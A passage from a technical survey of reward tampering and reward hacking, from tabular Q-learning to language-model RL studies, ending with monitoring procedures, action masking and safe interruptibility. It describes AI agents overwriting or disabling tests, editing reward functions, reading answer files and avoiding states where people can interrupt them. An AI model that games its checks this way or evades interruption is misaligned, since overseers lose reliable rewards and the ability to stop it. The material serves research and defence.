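*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, looked for such a habit. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in Python), while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then measured the difference in how often the two copies wrote comprehensions. If the first copy used them in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points.

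They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In two tests of honesty, the late checkpoint's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, they measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its reward. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original gpt-oss-120b.

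These results support one of Christiano's claims, that ordinary training on tasks can make a model more responsive to its grader. They also fit Turner's amendment, since the method works only on a model that already has a concept of a grader. But Højmark and colleagues measured whether models comply with a grader's preferences, and none of these tests gave the model a way to change the grader.

### Agents that avoid what would change them

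Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, defended part of Turner's position with a different argument. Suppose that reward and task agree closely in an agent's first experiences, that the agent comes to want the task, and that it later understands how training works. It may then foresee that tampering would be highly rewarded and that the reward would change what it wants. Since it currently wants the task, it has a reason to avoid tampering. Many people avoid addictive drugs for the same reason, even though they expect to enjoy them.

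In Turner's version of the example, an agent has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry it found. A new maze contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, it can stay out of the maze, and that experience never enters its training data.

A critic answered that an agent able to predict the update must also be able to predict the reward of 100, and would go and get it. Whether this follows depends on how the agent makes decisions. A planner that picks the action with the highest predicted reward will enter the maze. But an agent can predict rewards accurately and still rank its plans by something else it has learned to value, such as raspberries. We cannot tell from the convergence theorems which kind of agent a given training run will produce.

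Byrnes's mechanism works only if the agent wanted something other than reward before the tempting opportunity arose. If Christiano is right that small gaps between reward and task turn up in nearly every episode, the agent has no safe period to form that preference. Christiano raised this objection, saying that the argument works only if reward and task match almost perfectly in practice.

The agent must also control its own exploration. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.9/n$, the program picks the random actions, so the agent's preferences cannot stop it from tampering on those visits. If tampering were possible only in a distant room, the agent could stay several exploratory moves away from the door, which would make accidental entry far rarer. A language model has more control because its own probabilities determine what it samples, and a capable model might deliberately restrict its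 exploration.

Byrnes did not offer this as reassurance. An agent that protects its current goals from change will also protect bad ones, including goals its designers still want to correct.

### Choosing an untried action because of its predicted reward

A tabular Q-learner cannot learn that tampering gives a reward of 10 until it has tampered. An agent with a model of its environment can predict this reward in advance, for example by reading the code that computes its score. In the example, it would predict a value of 100 for tampering and 10 for work, so it would tamper on its first visit.

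It does not need to be sure. Suppose the agent thinks that tampering will work with probability $q$, and that a failed attempt pays nothing for one step, after which it can return to work. An attempt is then worth

$$100\,q + 9\,(1-q) = 9 + 91\,q$$

This exceeds 10 when $q$ is above 1.1%. If a failed attempt instead ends all future reward, attempting is worth $100\,q$, which exceeds 10 only when $q$ is above 10%. A harsher penalty for failure therefore deters a planner until it is more confident of success.

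Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that advanced agents have an incentive to intervene in the provision of their reward, because no observation can separate a reward from what it stands for. If a large reward signals that people are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

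Cohen and Hutter give a concrete version in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and the agent reads it through a camera. Past rewards match both the number on the box and the number in the camera's view, so a rational agent would want to know which one future rewards will match. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, and from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

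Here the agent tampers once as a deliberate experiment, without any random exploration, because the test risks little reward and the answer is valuable. The argument assumes that the agent has no strong prior belief that the box is what counts, that the test does not put much reward at risk, and that the agent chooses its plans for the sake of reward. Cohen and Hutter consider these assumptions plausible, but Turner's supporters reject the last one for most trained systems. A person can understand how a drug acts on the brain without wanting to take it, and an agent might likewise understand the camera but care about the world.

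An answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that simple training methods can produce planners, in which case this concerns more than designs like AIXI, where the programmers build the planning in. It compares two networks, both trained with REINFORCE to choose between a left lever that gives a reward of 1 and a right lever that gives 0. The first network receives no input and learns to pick left. If the rewards are swapped after training, it keeps picking left. The second network has a memory and receives the history of its rewards, and the rewards are sometimes swapped during training. After training, when its weights no longer change, it still responds to a swap by changing levers after a few failures, perhaps five.

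The second network has learned a procedure for finding reward. If its input also included a note identifying which lever pays, it could learn to switch levers without failing first. The trained policy may plan even though REINFORCE itself has no model and does no planning. However, the network learned this procedure because the payments kept changing during training, and a system that always trains on the same fixed rewards has less need of it.

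The experiment by Højmark and colleagues gives some evidence that language models can respond to rewards they have only read about. The models read documents describing what graders prefer, and their code shifted toward those preferences, although no grader had rewarded the change. For such a model, few past attempts at tampering are weak evidence that it won't tamper once it learns that tampering increases its reward.

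### Valuing an untried action by generalisation

An agent that makes no predictions about reward can still come to favour an action it has never tried, if its estimates share parameters. Updates for other actions can then change the untried action's estimate, which would stay the same if the estimates were stored in a table.

Suppose an agent that writes software can edit the program it is working on or the file that records its score. It estimates the value of an edit by adding two weights, one shared by all file edits and one specific to that kind of file. All weights start at 0. Editing the program turns out to be worth 10, and each update moves both of the weights involved by the same amount, so both settle at 5. The estimate for editing the score file rises to 5, because it includes the shared weight, although the agent has never touched that file. The agent will still prefer to edit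 the program when it can. But if the program is locked and the only alternative is to wait, with an estimated value of 3, the greedy action is to edit the score file.

Generalisation can also lower the estimated value of tampering. If the agent had lost reward for editing files without permission, for example, the shared weight would be negative. The direction of the effect depends on what the network treats as similar, which is hard to predict from its design.

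Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how strongly updates affect choices in other states. In a typical run of DQN on Atari games, a single update changes the greedy action in about 10% of all states. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Over a run of ten million updates, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. Most of these changes do not improve the policy, since each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states after performance had levelled off.

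This churn is a form of exploration that ε does not measure. Schaul and colleagues set ε to zero after the first 2% of training, and the agent still learned well in many games. When they also made it choose actions with an older, rarely updated copy of the network, performance collapsed in most games. Setting ε to zero may therefore not stop a network from trying new actions.

However, churn seems more likely to make an action greedy when its estimate is already close to the best, and churn decreased when the researchers used a method that widens the differences between estimates. So a tampering action with a very low estimate is less likely to become greedy by accident. Atari games also have at most 18 actions, so these results provide little evidence about a response that requires many unlikely choices in a row.

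### What each pattern of tries allows us to conclude

The first step in applying a theorem to a particular agent is to check how often and when the agent tried tampering. The table applies when tampering would yield more reward than the task in the long run.

| Tries of tampering | What the theorems guarantee | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Nothing about its estimate | Starting values, shared parameters, and whether the agent can predict the reward |
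| Rarely | Nothing after a finite number of tries | Step size, luck, and the estimate for the task at that time |
| Early | Nothing from the timing alone | Whether the first reward comes before the agent has learned to value the task |
| Without end | A tabular Q-learner comes to prefer it, if the other conditions hold | Whether those conditions do hold |

If the agent never tried tampering, no reward from tampering has shaped its behaviour. For a greedy tabular learner with a low starting value, a record of no tampering is good evidence that it will not start while training continues in the same way. In the example with 1,000 actions, an agent that has not tampered in its first million visits has a 0.2% chance of a first try in the next nine million. The same record is much weaker evidence about a network whose estimates generalise. For an agent that plans, a single new document about its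 reward process could change its behaviour.

A few tries at tampering can leave the agent's behavior unchanged or make it switch to tampering. Suppose tampering works only one time in five, so its average reward is 2, still twice that of work. With a step size of 1 and the estimate for work settled at 10, a failed first try sets the estimate for tampering to 9, and the agent goes back to work. A successful first try sets it to 19, and the agent keeps tampering. Two agents trained the same way can therefore end up with opposite habits. Someone who finds a handful of attempts in a log should check whether they earned reward and whether they became more frequent afterwards.

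Early tries at tampering deserve the most attention, because the agent has little other experience to weigh against them. Turner accepted this, and advised keeping the reward button out of an agent's reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. A pretrained model may never go through a period when it lacks this foresight, since it can think about reward from the first rollout. A developer can still inspect the first few thousand rollouts more closely than later ones, and fix any exploit before the model has received much reward from it.

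The convergence theorem applies only if the agent never stops trying every action. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested such an agent, a Q-learner on a grid. Its ε never fell, its table was small, and it settled on the corrupt cell. That result also depends on the agent seeking the highest observed reward. They also tested agents that visit every cell and then settle on one picked at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. These agents explored the corrupt cell too, but their average true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77, with wide variation between runs.

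The theorem's guarantee does not extend to large neural networks, because its other conditions fail for them even if tampering never stops. A developer who sees a network tamper repeatedly and earn more reward each time should still expect the tampering to increase, because every common training method strengthens actions that earn more than the alternatives. Experiments are needed to find out how often real models come to tamper repeatedly and earn more by it.

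## Measuring when trained models discover reward exploits

Comparing a language model before and after reinforcement learning can show that training made it exploit its reward more often. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. The comparison does not show how the model found the exploits during training or how long it took. To study this, researchers build environments with known flaws, record the rollouts at every training step, and look for the onset, the step at which the model starts using an exploit regularly.

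### Experiments that supply the exploit

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a curriculum of environments that began with mild exploits and moved on to more serious ones. In rare cases, the trained models edited their own reward function. The curriculum probably helped as training on easy problems before hard ones does, because reward for mild exploits can make related but more serious ones more likely.

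*Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini can game their tasks without a curriculum, after repeatedly reflecting on their earlier attempts within one context.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about reward exploits, either by describing them in the prompt or by training the model on synthetic documents about them, such as invented news articles and blog posts. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real coding environments from Anthropic's own training, where the exploits worked. The model learned to use them and also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The experiment shows that training can amplify an exploit the model already knows about, but not how long a model would take to find the exploit by itself, because the researchers had already told it what the exploits were.

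Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe a March 2026 reproduction at the UK AI Security Institute. They used two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models, all with public weights, and programming problems with three working exploits. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or change the test report to "passed".

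In one set of runs, the prompt described the exploits and prohibited their use. All four models learned to use them anyway at most strengths of the KL penalty. In another set, the prompt did not mention exploits, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents. The models learned to hack in all four Olmo runs but in none of the four GPT-OSS runs.

Before reinforcement learning, the document-trained models mentioned the specific exploits 25–30% of the time when asked general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for models without the documents. But they very rarely used the exploits unless the prompt encouraged it, and the models without the documents never did. The GPT-OSS models learned to hack when they had both the documents and the encouraging prompt, so they were able to use the exploits. Without that prompt, they may have tried the exploits too rarely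 for training to reinforce them.

Golechha and colleagues also had to increase exploration before the document-trained models learned to hack. They sampled more responses per problem and raised the clipping limit, which caps how much an update can increase the probability of a sampled token. This limit is called "epsilon high", but it is not the ε of ε-greedy exploration. They also chose problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the time, so training would rarely reward honest solutions instead of exploits.

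Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, measured how much training on such documents changes the starting rate of exploit attempts. They showed Claude Haiku models the code that would grade their programs, including comments that pointed out a flaw. A baseline model tried to overwrite the test function in 0.02% of cases. A model trained on documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking tried in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03% of all cases. At these rates, 60,000 rollouts would include about 12 attempts by the baseline model and 54 by the document-trained one, 18 of them successful.

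Realistic further training, on example conversations or with reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, brought the rate back to about zero. A developer therefore needs to measure the starting rate on the exact model that will undergo the risky training, because a rate from an earlier version may be several times too high or too low.

### Exploits that nobody taught deliberately

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers and the target and another with the test, and can edit both. It can pass the test by solving the puzzle, changing the target to something it can reach, or making the test always return "true". A separate check, not used in training, recorded whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

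Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO on 4,000 puzzles for about 625 steps. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then took models that had not learned to hack, fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the GRPO training. About 190 of these solutions, or 1.2%, were cheats. o4-mini sometimes cheated without being asked to when it could not find an answer, and the researchers had kept every solution that passed the test.

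After this preparation, hacking emerged in several models within 100 steps. It peaked at 80–90% of responses in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B but stayed below 20% in two smaller models, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that the few cheating examples caused the difference.

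In a further test on three small models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 solutions and varied the share that cheated. Hacking began later with 5% than with 10% or 20%. The examples also influenced which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-7B overrode the test, as the examples did, while a 3B model that had learned to hack without them changed the target.

Other attempts to elicit hacking with reinforcement learning mostly failed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The problem descriptions contained hidden hints about the exploits. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

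A supervised experiment suggests that a model's tendency to use exploits mattered as well as its ability to find them. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of the exploits in a different set when asked to look for them. When not asked, GPT-OSS-20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3-32B did in fewer than 5%. A test that asks a model to look for exploits can therefore greatly overestimate how often it will use them during training.

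Whether a model learns to exploit its reward depends as much on the environment as on the model. An environment with more kinds of exploit gives the model more chances to find one it can use. In the UK reproduction, GPT-OSS-120B failed to learn the three exploits from documents alone. But Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the same model and Kimi K2.5 reliably learned to hack across a diverse set of exploitable coding environments.

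### Biases planted in a judge

When a language model grades the answers, the model being trained may exploit a bias in the judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an environment called CHERRL, where they choose the bias. One judge scores the quality of each answer, and a second adds 0.5 if the answer has a particular feature. The features were particular words, a fixed output format, phrases that bless the reader, and praise for the answer itself. The model being trained, Qwen3-4B, was never told about the bonus.

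They defined the onset as the point when two measures had both passed their thresholds: the average gap between the total score and the quality score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the rewarded feature. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

They trained on two datasets, one for following instructions (VerInstruct) and one for health questions (HealthBench). To measure how each feature related to task success, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. For example, if a feature appears in 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones, the odds ratio is (0.10/0.90)/(0.17/0.83), or 0.54. A value below 1 means the feature tends to accompany failure.

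| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Output format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | not reported | none |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
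| HealthBench | Output format | not reported | none |

Within each dataset, a lower odds ratio goes with a later onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good answers gains probability along with them, before the model has responded to the bonus itself. The pattern also held when they changed the size of the bonus. But the evidence comes from only six settings, and the two latest onsets are for self-praise. Self-praise may have started late because it was rare at first, which the odds ratio does not measure.

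Wang and colleagues also attribute the two cases without hacking to rarity, and think longer training might have led to hacking. This explanation is plausible for the blessing phrases, because Qwen3-4B produced them 99% of the time when told to. It is less clear for the format, which the model produced only 66% of the time even when told to. On VerInstruct, where the model did discover the format bonus, its use of the format also grew unusually slowly.

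### How well the starting rate predicts the onset

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested the effect of rarity directly. The AI company trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write a story about an ancient forest and gave extra reward for a word that the prompt did not mention. Each run lasted 100 steps with 128 responses per step.

| Rewarded word | Share of responses at the start | Steps until half of responses contained it |
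|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (48% at step 100) |

The rarer the word, the longer training took to make it common. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare to emerge, and that rarer ones only take longer. The experiment supports this only for fairly common exploits. At its starting rate, "Tuesday" would appear about 20 times in the run's 12,800 responses. An exploit with a one-in-a-million probability per response would have only a 1.3% chance of appearing at all in a run of that length.

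The lowest starting rates are also uncertain. All the shares in the table are multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared once in 640 responses. If so, its true rate could have been from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that the starting rate alone was not enough to predict the onset, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked. Their dataset contains 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems, across 33 combinations of settings. In most runs, the prompt named a function, run_tests(), that would check the program. The model could write its own version of this function, and passing that version earned as much reward as passing the real tests.

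A model that hacked more often at the start sometimes reached the onset much later than one that rarely hacked. For the same starting model, the onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem.

GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group, which helps explain why the starting hacking rate is not enough to predict how a model will develop. A successful hack gains no advantage if the other responses solve the problem without hacking, but a large one if they fail. Two models with the same average hacking rate can therefore develop very differently, depending on whether they hack on problems they could also solve.

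This also fits the effect of problem order. When Deng and colleagues put the easy problems first, hacking became dominant earlier than with many other orders. They suggest this happened because the difficult problems were left for later, when few correct solutions competed with the exploit.

Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 also made the onset earlier. Part of this effect comes from measuring time in steps. With 16 problems per step, 64 rollouts per problem produce 1,024 samples per step, while 16 rollouts produce 256, so the model has four times as many chances to find the exploit by any given step. An onset that comes earlier in steps therefore may not come earlier in total samples.

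The experiments with hidden words are consistent with these findings. In those experiments, Prime Intellect varied only the rewarded word and kept the model, prompt and training settings the same. When it instead kept the word "silver" and changed how it scored the visible task, half of responses contained the word after 38 to 77 steps, depending on the scoring. Hacking emerged fastest when the visible task was almost impossible and slowest when the model could steadily improve at it. The starting rate is therefore informative about how soon hacking emerges mainly when other conditions are similar.

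### Predicting the onset from smaller runs

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, also called SimHack, that predicts when hacking begins from the full set of training conditions. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and any other response. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of responses and updates the probabilities, including those for problems outside the batch, because a rewarded hack on one problem can encourage hacking on others.

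They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset for the larger one under eight combinations of settings. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. For comparison, they took ten real runs for each combination and used the median of five to predict the median of the other five. That prediction was off by 23.5%, because a median of five runs is noisy, while the simulator can average over 100 simulated runs, which take little compute.

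The 11.3% average error includes one combination where both methods had an error of exactly zero. Hacking probably never took over in those runs, since the researchers recorded the final step as the onset for any run where it didn't. Without that combination, the average error is 12.9%.

Four training orders chosen with the simulator's help delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard ones. But the simulator needs earlier runs in which the model has already hacked, so it cannot predict an exploit that nobody has seen. The tests also used the same pool of problems and the same family of models. Estimating the starting probabilities took 1,024 samples for each of 992 problems, or about a million in total.

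### Discovery within a single rollout

An agent can also find an exploit while its weights stay fixed. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had language models play the word-guessing game Wordle with access to a set of files, one of which contained the answer. Each model played 20 series of ten games and remembered the earlier games in each series.

GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games before they first read the answer file. After that, they almost always read it again in later games. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never read it in this set-up.

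Memory is a simpler explanation for the repeated hacking that Roth and colleagues call "addictive". A model has to explore to find the file the first time, but it can then reopen the file with a single command. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of the first hack, because a series that contains a hack is more likely to come from a model that hacks often.

Short tests can therefore underestimate how often models find exploits in long rollouts. For example, a 10% chance of finding an exploit in each game becomes a 65% chance of finding at least one over ten games. In separate experiments with single games, most models hacked more often when the games were harder, such as when Wordle allowed fewer guesses.

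### Which of these exploits are tampering

Strictly defined, reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward. Several of the experiments involve tampering, but in others the models only exploit a flawed reward or take a forbidden shortcut.

| Exploit | Tampering in the strict sense? |
|---|---|
| Editing the reward function (Denison and colleagues) | Yes |
| Overwriting the test function (Hu and colleagues) | Yes |
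| Changing the test report to "passed" (Golechha and colleagues) | Yes |
| Exiting early, or returning an object equal to anything (Golechha and colleagues) | Yes, if disabling a check counts as changing it |
| Making the test always return "true" (Khalifa and colleagues) | Yes |
| Changing the target of the puzzle (Khalifa and colleagues) | Borderline, because the test is intact but checks a different puzzle |
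| Writing a replacement for the test function (Deng and colleagues) | Yes |
| Memorising the examples in the prompt (Deng and colleagues, in 20 of the 325 runs) | No |
| Using a feature the judge favours (Wang and colleagues) | No |
| Including a secretly rewarded word (Prime Intellect) | No |
| Reading a file that contains the answer (Roth and colleagues) | No |

The onsets between steps 68 and 478 in CHERRL therefore don't show how quickly models learn to tamper. The best evidence on timing comes from *SimHack* and *Countdown-Code*, where models did tamper with their tests, but in both, tampering took only a few lines of code within a single response. A model that had to find and alter a protected grading system over many steps would face a much harder search.

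### A procedure for monitoring a training run

The first step is to define exactly what counts as an exploit and count different kinds separately. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining exploits of a learned judge, a test suite and the surrounding software into one rate. It also recommends reporting whether the model could see the tests, how researchers identified exploits, how many runs they made, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

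The next step is to estimate the starting exploit rate, using the model, prompts and sampling settings of the planned run. If a developer draws 50 responses to each of 1,000 problems and finds five successful exploits, the average rate is 0.01%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003% to 0.023%. A run of 500 steps with 256 rollouts each has 128,000 rollouts, so the developer should expect about 13 exploits at the starting rate, or between 4 and 30 across the confidence interval.

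The developer should also check which problems the exploits came from. If all five came from the same problem, the model hacks that problem about 10% of the time, and a group of 16 rollouts on it has an 81% chance of containing an exploit. The model will then probably discover the exploit the first time the problem comes up in training. If the exploits are spread evenly across problems, each group has a 0.16% chance of containing one, and the first exploit could appear at almost any point in the run.

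EleutherAI tested importance sampling as a way to estimate the rate of exploits too rare to count directly. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words that favoured an exploit, measured how often it then hacked, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to produce those words itself. Early in training, the estimates were about 100 to 100,000 times too low. At the first checkpoint, the method gave a rate of 3 in a billion, while ordinary sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. A low estimate from this method is therefore no reason to consider a run safe.

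The trend in the estimates was more useful, as it separated the exploits that later became common from those that did not. But this was an easy test, because most of the negative cases came from models that had not trained on exploits. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the trend would give a useful warning during reinforcement learning.

Developers can look for the first exploit that earns reward during training by running a second set of tests that does not affect the reward, then flagging every response that passes the training tests but fails the second set. Someone has to read the flagged responses, because some will be legitimate attempts with bugs that the training tests missed. Tampering is often simpler to check for. In *Countdown-Code*, a legitimate response only fills in a blank for the answer, while every hack also changes the test, the target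 or the given numbers, so comparing the files before and after each response detects all of the hacks.

Searching the model's reasoning for words such as "cheat" or "bypass" is likely to miss the first exploits. In EleutherAI's experiment, the reasoning behind 35 of the 56 exploits at an early checkpoint contained no such words, and those exploits seemed to be accidental. At a later checkpoint, only 17% of exploits lacked such words. In CHERRL, monitors that read the reasoning step by step missed the hacking in three of six runs. An automated investigator that compared answers from different stages of training identified when the hacking began in all six, with an average error of 20 steps.

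After the first rewarded exploit, the developer should check how often the exploit appears at nearly every step. In Prime Intellect's runs, the hidden word went from almost absent to half of all responses in about 20 steps, so checking only every 50 steps could miss the entire rise. It also helps to check the rewards of the other responses in the group, since training reinforces an exploit most when the others fail.

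Finally, measuring how often exploits emerge requires repeating the run with several random seeds. If an exploit takes over in 30% of runs, the chance of missing it is 70% with one run, 17% with five, and 3% with ten. *Steering RL Training* also calls multiple seeds critical for judging whether a countermeasure works. For example, Prime Intellect found that "silver" took off at step 41 instead of step 64 when the model was told not to write about metals. The instruction may have backfired, but repeated runs would be needed to rule out chance.

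## Withholding actions and interrupting the learner

A monitor can flag an exploit only after the agent has used it. To prevent the first use, a designer can remove the action from the agent's options. If the agent needs the action in some situations, people can instead interrupt the agent when it gets close to danger. Both measures change what the agent tries, and therefore what it learns.

### Masking an action

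An action mask lists the actions the agent may take in each state, and a tabular learner picks only from this list. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual method for softmax policies, which replaces a masked action's preference with a huge negative number, such as $-10^8$, just before computing the probabilities. The action's probability becomes practically zero, and training leaves its stored preference unchanged. Huang and Ontañón prove that the resulting update is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy.

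Q-learning converges to the best policy on the unmasked actions if the maximum in its update skips the masked ones and there is infinite exploration among the rest. The agent gives up any reward the masked actions could have earned, which is what the designer wants in the case of tampering.

The common alternative to withholding an action is to penalise it, but the agent then has to take the action at least once to receive the penalty. Penalties can also discourage exploration. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game, where most commands the agent can form are invalid. Agents with a mask that blocked invalid commands reached a return of 40 on all four map sizes. Agents that were penalised for invalid commands, or only lost a turn, earned at most 1 on every map except the smallest.

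A neural network that learns to avoid an action in some states can also learn to avoid it in states where it is useful. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, using Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The "descend" action works only on a staircase, and agents trained without a mask learned that it was useless everywhere else. Within 50 million frames, their probability of choosing it on a staircase had fallen from 2.3% to below 0.01%.

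### Lifting the mask

An agent learns nothing reliable about a masked action, so it can behave unpredictably if the designer later lifts the mask. In the earlier example with $\gamma = 0.9$, work gives a reward of 1 per step, tampering gives 10 and a third action gives 0. Suppose a Q-learner makes a million visits with tampering masked. Its Q-value for work settles at 10, while its Q-value for tampering stays at the starting value. If that value is 0 and the schedule $\varepsilon = 0.9/n$ continues, the agent has a 19% chance of trying tampering in its next million visits. If the starting value is 200, the agent tampers on the first visit without the mask.

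A REINFORCE learner may start tampering sooner. Suppose all three preferences start at 0 and the agent trains with the mask until it chooses work 99% of the time. The preferences for work and the third action are then about 2.3 and −2.3, while the preference for tampering is still 0. If the mask were then removed, the agent would choose tampering 9% of the time.

In the strategy game, Huang and Ontañón found that removing the mask after training lowered the return from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. On the largest map, the agent tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times per episode of at most 200 steps. The game ignored these commands, but a dangerous action would have taken effect.

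Zabounidis and colleagues found that their best masked agent without further aids had a return of 45.6 in Craftax, which fell to −0.9 when they removed the mask. The mask had determined which actions were allowed, so the network had never needed to distinguish states where an action was valid from states where it was not. They therefore trained the network to predict the mask as a side task. With these predictions in place of the mask, the return was 43.2.

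The predictions were 99% accurate, but this figure averages over many easy cases. A designer who relies on such a predictor should measure separately how often it allows the dangerous action. The predictor also needs correct labels during training, so it does not help with dangers that nobody has identified. A temporary mask can keep the reward button out of reach early in training, as Turner advised, but the designer still has to find out what the agent does once the mask is removed.

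### Interruptions as part of the policy

Interruptions can bias what an agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or, for a larger reward, carry boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The robot learns that going outside often earns nothing, so it stays inside, even though the designer cared more about getting the boxes in from outside.

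Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in the environment. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- $I(s)$ is the probability that the agent's program calls for an interruption in state $s$. It could be 1 when someone has pressed a stop button or when a robot is at the edge of a cliff, and 0 otherwise.
- $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy the agent must follow when interrupted, such as standing still.
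- $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys the call at time $t$.

Both $I$ and $\theta_t$ are part of the agent, not of the environment. They do not describe how often people press the button, only how likely the agent is to switch to $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ once someone has pressed it. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, the actions it carries out follow

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \theta_t\, I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1-\theta_t\, I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

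An agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is a sequence $\theta_t$ that rises to 1 and still lets the agent's own policy become optimal for the environment without interruptions. In the limit, the agent chooses actions as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong measure optimality from the situations the interrupted agent reaches, using the strong and weak standards of Lattimore and Hutter.

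An agent that maximises its reward under interruptions fails this test. In the paper's example, $\gamma = 0.5$ and the agent starts in state 1. Action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, while action b gives 0.9 and leads back to state 1. In state 2, a again gives 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which gives 0.

Without interruptions, always taking a is worth $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. If the agent obeys at least half of the interruptions, the same policy is worth at most

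$$1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5} = 1.75$$

Always taking b in state 1 is worth $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$, so the agent stays there and nobody ever interrupts it. It earns less than the 2 it could earn without interruptions, and it has learned to avoid the state where people can stop it.

### Exploring despite the interruptions

If the agent always obeyed, interruptions could keep it from ever trying some actions. Orseau and Armstrong therefore adapt the GLIE conditions. An interrupted policy is int-GLIE if the agent's own policy becomes greedy in the limit and the actions it carries out still include every state-action pair infinitely often. For $m$ actions and $n$ visits to a state, they choose

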